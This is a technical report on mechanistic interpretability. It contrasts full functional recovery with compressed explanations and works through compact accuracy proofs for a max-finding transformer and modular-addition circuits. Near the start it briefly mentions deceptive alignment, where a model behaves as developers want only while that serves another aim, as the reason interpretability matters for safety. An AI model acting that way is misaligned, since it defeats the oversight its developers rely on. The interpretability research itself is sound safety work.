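# Functional interpretability and compressed abstraction: two goals for understanding neural networks

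## The two goals and the terms they need

An explanation of a neural network describes what the network does or how it does it. People who write such explanations have one of two aims, and they do not always say which. Some want to recover what the network actually computes, including the odd cases where it goes wrong. Others want a shorter description that keeps only what seems to matter. For a very simple network, the same description can satisfy both aims. A large network usually needs a different description for each, and it is easy to mistake a good summary for a complete account.

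*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies a network's internal mechanisms. It is needed because engineers design the training procedure, not the solution it produces. This leaves a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Barez and colleagues consider the gap a safety problem because behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model acts as its developers want only while that serves some other aim.

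### The parts of a network

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a network as a collection of neurons arranged in a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

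The nonlinear function is often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would amount to one weighted sum. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of a number x. The first has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, both receive x, and their activations are added. For x = 3 the activations are 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they are 0 and 3, so the output is 3 both times.

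Most language models are transformers, which combine blocks of such neurons, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), with attention heads. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate list of activations for each token's position. An MLP works on one position at a time, while attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head scores that position and the ones before it, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to blend information from those positions. A head might, for example, copy a name from the start of a sentence to the position where it is needed again.

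A researcher can pause a network partway through its computation, change any activation and let the computation finish. Such a change is called an intervention. Ablating a part means canceling its contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching a part means replacing its activation with the one it had on a different input. If a researcher ablates the second neuron of the absolute-value network, the network still gives the right output for positive inputs but gives 0 for every negative input. This shows that the second neuron handles negative inputs, which the researcher could not learn from the intact network's outputs alone.

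Interventions also distinguish information a network uses from information it merely contains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt Harding's test for whether an activation represents a property of the input, such as being in French. The activation must carry information about the property, removing that information must make the network worse at its task, and patching in the activation from a French sentence must make the network more likely to mistake an English sentence for French.

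### Two goals, and how to judge an explanation

Authors have no settled names for the two goals. They write of faithfulness, simplicity, compactness, abstraction and functional understanding, and often use the same word in different senses, so this report uses two fixed terms. *Functional recovery* is the goal of describing what a network computes over a stated set of inputs and counting every error the description makes. *Compressed abstraction* is the goal of finding a description, shorter than the network, that keeps chosen aspects of its behaviour or mechanism and discards the rest. An explanation's *scope* is the set or distribution of inputs for which it is claimed to hold. Its *residual* is the part of the network's behaviour or activations that the explanation does not account for. Functional recovery requires reporting the residual, but compressed abstraction does not.

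Discussions of either goal tend to conflate three properties of an explanation. *Behavioural fidelity* is how closely the explanation's outputs match the network's. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is whether the explanation reaches its outputs by the same steps as the network. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to state the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah makes a related distinction between faithfulness and simplicity.

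These properties are independent. A complete printout of the weights matches the network in outputs and steps, but nobody could read it. For the absolute-value network, the formula 2·ReLU(x) − x is short and correct on every input, but the network does not calculate that way. The difference appears when we remove a part of each. At x = 3, ablating the network's first neuron changes the output from 3 to 0, whereas removing the ReLU term from the formula changes it to −3.

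*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how two groups, Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues, analysed the same algorithmic task and reached two seemingly valid explanations of the same model. The explanations proposed inconsistent mechanisms but agreed about the model's outputs, so the outputs could not settle which was right.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy* distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. The two notions correspond to behavioural fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness. However, the definition of explanatory faithfulness does not specify which activations to compare with each value. Somebody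 must decide this before checking for a match, because a short explanation has far fewer intermediate values than the network has activations.

Researchers disagree about whether there is one right way to decide. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation, and that researchers are trying to extract it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deny that a complex system has a single correct decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules. None of these levels is the real one, and which of them matters depends on what the researcher wants to do. This pluralist position seems hard to resist for compressed abstraction, because no one can choose what to drop without a purpose. It has less force against functional recovery,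 because a network's output on a given input doesn't depend on what anyone wants to know.

### Two meanings of "functional"

Authors use the word "functional" for nearly opposite things. Montavon and colleagues use "understanding" to mean a functional understanding, as opposed to a mechanistic or algorithmic one. They want to characterise the model's behaviour as a black box, without explaining its inner workings. Some researchers on online forums also use "functional" in this sense, for the map from inputs to outputs.

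In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) use "functional organisation" to mean the organised activity of the components that do some job in the system. These components are inside the network and may be neurons, circuits or patterns spread over many neurons. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), following the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, similarly defines a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. For Kästner and Crook, "functional understanding" therefore means understanding the mechanism, which Montavon and colleagues exclude from the term.

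Kästner and Crook have a practical reason for their choice. Testing a system on every possible input is rarely feasible, and they think people can anticipate what it will do on new inputs only if they know how its parts work together. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images from the internet with text. CLIP could classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary reliability tests did not predict this error, and a heatmap highlighting the label would show which part of the image led to the answer, but not why. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made such errors easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine an airport weapons scanner with the same weakness.

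"Functional recovery" follows the first usage in studying the function from inputs to outputs, but it is not restricted to black-box methods. Someone pursuing it may use any evidence, and for all but the smallest networks has to use the internals because there are too many inputs to test. For example, a model that accepts ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^47 possible inputs. The CLIP case connects the two usages, since a discovery about internal organisation let people predict outputs on images that nobody had tried.

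### A network that labels numbers

We can count the trade-offs in a small invented example. Suppose a network labels each integer from 0 to 999 as odd or even. It gets only three wrong, labeling 118 odd, 407 even and 862 odd.

One complete description is a lookup table with one bit for each integer, 1,000 bits in all. Another description is the rule "the label is the number's parity". The rule's length depends on the language it is written in, but 20 bits is a reasonable estimate if the language already has an operation for remainders. The rule agrees with the network on 99.7% of the inputs, and it can be corrected by listing the three exceptions. Identifying one number among 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, so the list adds about 30 bits.

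| Description | Approximate length | Disagreements with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,000 bits | 0 |
| Parity rule | 20 bits | 3 |
| Parity rule and list of exceptions | 50 bits | 0 |

The last row is an instance of a two-part code, the basic device of the minimum description length (MDL) principle in statistics. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimises the sum L(H) + L(D|H). The first term is the number of bits it takes to describe the hypothesis, and the second is the number it takes to describe the data with the hypothesis's help. When the data are a network's outputs and the hypothesis is an explanation of them, the sum becomes

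L(explanation) + L(data given explanation).

In the example, this is 20 + 30. The principle guards against explanations so crude that most of the data must still be spelled out, and against explanations so detailed that they are no shorter than the data.

The second part can be written in more than one way. Because the order of the exceptions does not matter, one can number all possible sets of three integers and send the number of the right set, which takes log₂ of (1,000 choose 3), or a little over 27 bits. Telling the receiver that there are three exceptions takes a few more bits. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses an index of this kind. One can also treat the rule as a forecast that is right with probability 0.997. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) sets out a version of this for labels with known inputs, in which each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability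 the model gave that label. A label that follows the rule takes 0.004 bits and one that breaks it takes 8.4. The total for all 1,000 integers is 29.5 bits, nearly the same as for the plain list.

About 30 bits of the network's behaviour lie outside the parity rule, and the total description length is nearly the same whether we write these exceptions into the explanation or leave them in the second part of the code as unexplained data. We therefore cannot choose between the two goals by description length alone. Functional recovery keeps both parts of the code, while compressed abstraction keeps only the first.

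Now suppose the labels control a valve, that "odd" opens it, and that 862 is the only number for which an open valve is dangerous. Someone who knows only the parity rule expects the valve to stay shut at 862, but it opens. The rule is 99.7% accurate, and it would be just as accurate if the third error had fallen on a harmless number. The bit count would also be the same, because 862 takes 10 bits like any other exception. Neither accuracy nor length measures harm, so a person who drops the residual has to know from some other source that nothing in it matters.

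Even with the complete 50-bit description, we do not know how the network works. It might use the last decimal digit of the number, or the last binary digit, or it might have memorised the answers one by one. Williams and colleagues point out that behaviour can still help, since different algorithms tend to fail on different inputs, and an unusual pattern of errors can suggest which one the network uses. If a network went wrong only on numbers ending in 7, we would first check whether it used the last decimal digit. Three scattered errors are much weaker evidence, and an intervention would be the better test.

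### Compression, approximation and understanding

Philosophers have their own terms for replacing a full description of a network with a short one. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that networks have always had explanations, because a full statement of the function and the input entails the output and so explains it, however complex the statement is. Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, and understanding depends on the reader. On their account, interpretation turns an explanation that someone cannot follow into one that the person can.

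They classify interpretations in several ways. A partial interpretation gives a new explanation of the same fact, while a total one also replaces the fact to be explained, as when a doctor learns that an unnamed variable *v* stands for radiologically white tissue and restates everything in those terms. An approximative interpretation replaces the network's function f(x) with a more understandable g(x) whose outputs are similar on some measure, such as the squared difference. The bare parity rule approximates the example network in this way, with an average squared difference of 0.003 if the labels are 0 and 1. An isomorphic interpretation keeps the structure and puts it in a more familiar form. Interpretations can also be local or global. The network makes no errors on the integers from 0 to 99, so the parity rule is exact there. Narrowing the scope is another way to get a description that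 is both short and true.

Erasmus and colleagues also describe the problem with trying to avoid approximation by brute force. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of simple questions, can imitate a neural network to any degree of accuracy, but in practice a tree that imitates a useful network well is very large. Making the tree smaller reduces its accuracy, while letting it grow loses the understanding that the approximation provided.

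Shortness alone does not produce understanding either. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a good explanation compresses observations by exploiting regularities in them, but they note that a zip file also compresses data without helping anyone understand it. They want explanations that are compressed in a form people can use and that are faithful to the network's internal steps. How much detail that takes depends on the purpose. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim, which they call Dmitry's Koan, that one can interpret a network only at some chosen scale of precision. A guarantee about a safety-critical system requires more precision than a crude attempt at steering. An extended version adds that one must also choose how to measure precision. Tools also introduce assumptions. Using sparse autoencoders, for instance, relies on the assumption that a network's concepts are linear directions, few of which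 are active at once.

"Short" also has more than one meaning. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish parsimony (the number of entities an explanation posits), conciseness (its length in bits against a background theory) and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates it). These can rank the same explanations differently. The figure of 20 bits for the parity rule was plausible because the background theory included the idea of a remainder, and a reader without that idea would need a longer message. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary when no small edit improves its log-accuracy minus its complexity. With both terms in bits, that quantity is the negative of the two-part code length. For explanations with many numerical parts, the length also depends on how precisely the numbers are written. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*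 warns that the precision of a model's parameters affects the balance between the two terms.

All of this presupposes that networks have descriptions people can understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists this among the informal working assumptions of mechanistic interpretability: networks encode variables in their activations, successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and the circuits implement algorithms that have some human-understandable description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the assumption as an explicit conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form holds that everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, within some class of explanatory complexity, is understandable to humans. The weak form holds this for most of what is important. The principle fails to the extent that networks depend on what Ayonrinde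 and Jaburi call alien concepts, which are important to the computation but can't be translated into human terms with any amount of effort.

They argue that interpretability would face insurmountable obstacles if even the weak form of the principle were false, but they offer no argument that the principle is true, and they leave the complexity class undefined. The weak form may be enough for compressed abstraction. It is less reassuring to anyone worried about the number 862, because an account of most of what is important can omit the one case that someone needed to know about.

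The two goals conflict only when an explanation must be shorter than the shortest complete description. If the example network made no errors, the 20-bit rule would serve both goals. With three errors, a complete description takes about 50 bits, which is still a twentieth of the table's length, so the goals conflict only if the explanation must be shorter than that. For a large network, the limit is how much a person is willing to read, and a billion weights of 16 bits each take 16 billion bits to write down. A far shorter exact description may exist, but no general procedure can find the shortest one. When a short explanation leaves errors, it is therefore hard to know whether the network is irregular or the researcher has missed something. For example, suppose a network mislabels all 143 multiples of 7 below 1,000. Listing these exceptions one at a time takes more bits than the whole lookup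 table, but a researcher who notices the pattern can cover them all with a single extra clause.

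## Proving how accurate a max-finding transformer is

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured what is lost by shortening a description of a network, using a transformer small enough to test on every possible input. They turned an explanation of the network into mathematical proofs that it answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly, then compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it could guarantee.

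### A network that picks the largest number

The network receives k whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. In the main experiment k is 4, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Their average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

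In a network this simple, the weight matrices multiply out into a few tables. One 64 × 64 table gives the attention score of each token, depending on which token is in the last position. A second, the copying table C, gives the effect of each attended token on the scores of the 64 possible answers. A third, the direct table D, gives the effect that the last token has by bypassing the attention head. Two smaller tables hold the effects of position. Leaving position aside, the score of an answer a is

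score(a) = Σᵢ αᵢ C(tᵢ, a) + D(t_last, a),

where tᵢ is the i-th token and αᵢ is its share of the attention. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

Gross and colleagues' one-sentence explanation of the network is that it attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by one, almost regardless of the last token. Attention shares are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the input 48, 49, 50, 20, about 73% of the attention goes to 50, 21% to 49 and 6% to 48. The copying table then mostly favours 50 as the answer.

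The explanation gives no reason to expect a correct output when all four numbers are below about 7, because the copying table does not reliably favour the matching answer for numbers that small. This affects roughly 0.01% of inputs. The explanation also leaves out small values in the position tables and the direct table. When Gross and colleagues set the positional part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy only changed from 99.92% to 99.93%.

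### Turning the explanation into a guarantee

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the method in terms of a *verifier*, a program V(θ, E) that takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E and returns a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. In the max-finding case, the explanation enters through the design of the program, and each way of using it leads to a different program. Every program comes with a theorem that

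V(θ, E) ≤ accuracy(θ) for all possible weights θ.

A proof about a particular network consists of this theorem and a record of running the program on that network's weights. Since the theorem covers all possible weights, a wrong explanation can produce a low guarantee but not a false one. For example, running a max-finding verifier on a network that had learned to output the smallest number would give a guaranteed accuracy close to zero.

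The guarantee applies to the uniform distribution over all possible inputs, so it covers inputs that nobody has tried. But the theorem treats the weights as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Gross and colleagues leave accounting for this rounding to future work.

They measure the length of a proof by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or steps of arithmetic, needed to run the program. This differs from description length, because "try every input" takes very few bits to state but may take longer than the age of the universe to carry out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless treat the amount of computation needed for checking as a measure of simplicity, reasoning that a good explanation should save work.

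The verifier has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. It replaces the unexplained part with the value that would lower accuracy the most, rather than with zero or an average. The verifier uses this value even if no real input produces it. The resulting bound is valid, but it may be far below the true accuracy.

### The proofs, from longest to shortest

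The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs. The compute required grows exponentially with k. For k = 20, Gross and colleagues estimate 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, about 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

The *cubic* proof divides the network into tables and uses the observation that position hardly matters. It checks only "pure" sequences, which contain the largest token, the last token and at most one other value, repeated to fill the remaining positions. To cover the input 10, 25, 50, 31, it checks sequences such as 10, 10, 50, 31 and 25, 25, 50, 31. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all the pure sequences formed this way from a mixed input, it is right on that input too.

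The theorem relies on the fact that a weighted average can't exceed its largest item, so a mixture of distracting tokens should do no more harm than the worst of them alone. But attention is divided among the tokens. If the proof put all of it on the worst token, the largest number would get none, and the guaranteed accuracy would be 0%. The theorem therefore accounts for how much attention each token could draw, and then takes the worst case over the order of the tokens.

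The cubic proof is named for the number of combinations of largest, last and third token, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than exponentially with k. At k = 4 the proof takes about 2²⁵ FLOPs, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average.

To run in less than cubic time, the program can no longer examine each possible third token separately. Gross and colleagues instead use the fact that attention falls off quickly for tokens below the largest. In the network they studied most closely, a wrong token can typically add up to about 43 points to a wrong answer's lead, relative to the attention on the largest token. Its smaller share of attention reduces this to about 13 if the token is one below the largest, 1.1 if it is three below, and 0.3 if it is four below. The copying table usually gives the right answer a margin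 of at least 7. The *subcubic* proof can therefore group all tokens that are far enough below the largest and assume the worst case for the whole group. The required gap is usually between 1 and 5. The proof counts inputs with a closer runner-up as errors, and in this network these alone make up about 6.9% of inputs.

The program also loses accuracy when it finds the worst case for each part of the network separately. Suppose two terms depend on the same quantity y, one as +y and the other as −y, with y between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0. Minimising each term separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because it uses y = 0 in the first term and y = 10 in the second, though no real input can have both values. Gross and colleagues reduce the problem by moving the average effect of the shared quantity from one term to the other before minimising. This raises the subcubic guarantee from 34.9% to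 70.2% with almost no extra computation.

The remaining strategies simplify the tables. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the attended number, so the attention table is close to *rank one*, which means each entry is roughly the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The program can then work with 128 numbers instead of 4,096 and bound the error this introduces. It can treat the direct table in a similar way.

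| Proof | What it uses | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | Separate tables; position hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | Much smaller tokens draw little attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | Attention depends on the attended number's size | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention | The same, with a cheaper error bound | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |
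| Quadratic attention and direct table | Cheaper error bounds for both tables | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks, with FLOPs and dimensions rounded to powers of two. The methods in the last four rows need about the same amount of compute. Their formulas for computing time differ, so the low-rank methods might be worthwhile with a larger vocabulary, but in this experiment they lost a lot of accuracy and saved little or no compute.

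Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten the part of the proof that bounds the copying table. They found no efficient way to bound it without multiplying out its matrices, and they suspect this is because they don't understand how the network copies 64 different tokens through only 32 dimensions.

### What the comparison of 151 networks found

Combining all these options gave 102 strategies, which Gross and colleagues ran on every network. They plotted the FLOPs of each proof against the ratio of guaranteed to true accuracy and found that shorter proofs gave looser bounds. The cubic proof guaranteed about 95% of the true accuracy, and the basic subcubic proof about 70%. A short explanation can thus come with a guarantee about the real network, including its exceptions, but compression leaves more inputs on which the proof can't guarantee a correct answer.

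A typical network is 99.92% accurate, so it makes about 13,000 errors on the 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 inputs uncertified. All of the errors must be among them, because the certified inputs are provably correct, but the proof doesn't distinguish the 13,000 errors from the other 777,000 inputs. It still narrows down where the errors can be, which the statement "the network outputs the largest number" doesn't do.

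Understanding is still useful despite the trade-off. When Gross and colleagues compared networks using the same type of proof, the bounds tended to be tighter where the attention table was closer to rank one, meaning that the simplification was more faithful to the network. The clearest of these trends was only moderate, with an R² of 0.41. Across different types of proof, more understanding goes with looser bounds, because the proofs that use the most understanding also compress the most. They identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

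Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by its *unexplained dimensionality*, the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Checking every input assumes no structure, so it requires 64 answer scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs only the entries of the tables. Three tables of 64 × 64 and two of 64 × 4 have 12,800 entries, which rounds to the 2¹⁴ in the table above. Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter, a correlation the researchers call suggestive.

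The measure's obvious weakness is that it treats the structural assumptions as true, so a false assumption lowers the count as much as a true one. We have to use the guaranteed accuracy to check them. The count also changes little among the shorter proofs. It falls by about half between the cubic proof and the last row of the table, while the guarantee drops from 95.3% to 28.3%.

The same strategies worked on 604 further networks, with longer inputs and in some cases a larger vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 64, the cubic proof guaranteed at least 94.1% accuracy for inputs of length k = 5, 91.4% for k = 10 and 88.4% for k = 20, each in under two minutes. For k = 20 there are about 10³⁶ possible inputs, too many to test them all. This seems to me the best evidence in the study that mechanistic understanding can be useful in practice. However, the evidence only covers longer inputs for the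 same simple architecture, and deeper networks raise a different problem.

### Why small errors add up

Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each shifting a score up or down by 0.01. If the directions are independent and random, the total shift is typically about 0.1, because most of the effects cancel. Without a proof that they cancel, a worst-case bound has to allow for all of them shifting the score in the same direction, for a total of 1.0.

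Multiplying matrices makes the gap much wider, and the attention table is a product of four. Gross and colleagues removed the main structure from each matrix and asked how much the remainder could change the difference between two attention scores. In the network they examined most closely, the largest possible change was just under 1.85, while increasing the attended number by one changes the score by about 7 in the same units. The remainder is therefore harmless, but proving this with little computation is difficult.

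| How the error is bounded | Largest possible error | Equivalent steps in the attended number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 | about 400 |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. For the four matrices, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Multiplying the values assumes that the direction each matrix stretches most is also the one the next matrix stretches most. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, takes less compute but is cruder. It gives an error bound larger than the entire effect of moving from 0 to 63, so a proof that relied on it could not even show that the network favors larger numbers.

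Gross and colleagues found better inequalities for this case. One brings the bound down to 5.67. Another takes less computation because it never multiplies the matrices together, but it gives a bound of 97. When they switched to the second version for the attention table, the guarantee for this network fell from 64% to 29%, even though the network and the basic explanation of what it does had not changed.

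A check by Gross and colleagues suggests that the errors they call structureless have some structure. When they replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values, the largest error averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real figure of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. The errors were also larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest this is because the runner-up tends to be further away when the largest number is high, so there was less need for training to remove the noise.

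### Whether the method can grow

The main objection to compact proofs is that worst-case bounds get looser as networks get larger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open problem to obtain informative bounds for much larger models. Gross and colleagues agree, but they think the difficulty is in understanding the network rather than in proving the bound. In their view, a loose bound means the researcher has probably missed something about the network.

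That reply works for the copying table, which Gross and colleagues neither understand nor know how to compress. It is less convincing for accumulated noise, because a researcher may have good reason to believe that many small errors cancel without having a short proof. Gross and colleagues speculate that often no short, human-readable reason exists. In that case the bound is loose because a proof is required, and a better explanation would not tighten it. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, has taken this approach, and ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* links to a heuristic estimate for the same max-finding network.

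Other researchers have kept the guarantees. Besides proofs for networks that perform modular addition and group operations, there is now an attempt to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, an auxiliary model that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features, few of which are active at once. In principle, a general recipe could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network on which it was trained. If εₗ is the bound on the reconstruction error at layer l, the recipe gives

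εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where δₗ is the new error at that layer and Kₗ, the Lipschitz constant, is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 at every layer, the bound after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10.2. An error of 1% of a unit per layer has become a thousand times larger.

The experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but not for the full model. Much of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron at once, because the recipe approximates their joint effect by the effect of the strongest one. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on such interactions helped. In the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered,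 compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A heavier penalty concentrated more of the effect in the strongest feature but made the full reconstruction worse. The explicit formula covers only MLP layers; attention and normalisation are left for later work.

Guarantees are easier to obtain over a narrower scope. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates the search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular task, and provides guarantees about them. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), the guarantees are that a circuit agrees with the model over a continuous region of inputs, that this agreement is robust to patching, and that the circuit is minimal. The same paper notes that this approach and that of Gross and colleagues still work only on small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies attention mechanisms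 near a given input, but even there the bounds get looser as the model's dimension grows, and their looseness reaches 30.2 percentage points at one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

One can also change the network until a proof becomes possible. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used automated solvers to check claims about circuits that close quotation marks and match brackets. This worked directly in small models. At GPT-2 scale, searching for a circuit and then verifying it failed, and in the bracket task only the full set of 144 attention heads reproduced the model's behaviour exactly. Somani therefore removed the normalisation steps from a trained model, replaced the retained attention heads with short programs and recalibrated their outputs. A quotation-mark circuit built this way, with only three connections, passed verification. The proof applies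 to the rebuilt circuit, so drawing conclusions about the original model still requires establishing how closely the two agree.

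## Modular addition: explaining the part left as a black box

The max-finding transformer has no MLP, so the proofs about it didn't need to cover a layer of ReLU neurons. Modular addition is a common test case for small networks that do have one. The best-known explanation of networks trained on this task describes the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

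Adding modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by p. On a clock, where p = 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and only much later got the others right, a delay called grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned by the end.

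They found that the network places each number on a circle. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of the point at angle wa, where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past p takes the point round the circle again. The network combines the coordinates according to the identity

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

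and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each step round the circle is about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The identity gives 0.201 − 0.423 ≈ −0.223, which is the cosine of 102.9°, the angle of the number 2. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the other answers score below zero.

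With p = 113, one circle is not enough. For any k, some wrong answer lies only 1/113 of a turn from the right one and scores 0.998. The network therefore used five values of k and added the scores, since a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another.

The five cosine terms explain 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss (the measure of error used in training), while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines without changing accuracy. They concluded that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm, and Barez and colleagues still present it as the recovered algorithm in their 2026 survey.

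The claim that the network had been "fully" reverse engineered was too strong. Replacing the network's own scores with the five-term formula cut the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula does the task better than the network, so it leaves out something the network does. A compressed abstraction can omit this, but functional recovery would have to account for the difference. A larger omission was how the MLP works. The identity requires products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), but a ReLU neuron does not multiply its inputs. Nanda and colleagues showed that the right combinations can be read from the MLP's activations, but not how the neurons produce them.

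### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks do modular addition without multiplying. They compared two transformers that add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always blends the two inputs equally. The first uses the trigonometric algorithm, which they call the clock. The second uses an algorithm they call the pizza, which also places the numbers on circles but computes the answer from the midpoint of the two points.

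On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 and the midpoint of 0 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2, while the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. In general, pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. The points closer to a given line than to any other form two opposite slices of the circle.

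The method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. This weakness is visible in the formulas for the scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. The network makes up for this by using several circles, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the pizza network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

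Both complete networks answer every pair correctly, so comparing all their answers could not tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues measured how a score responds to a small change in each input's embedding. The responses should match if a network averages the inputs, since averaging treats them alike, but they can differ if it multiplies them, because the effect of changing one input then depends on the value of the other. The average similarity of the responses was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time and compared the pizza network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in those scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

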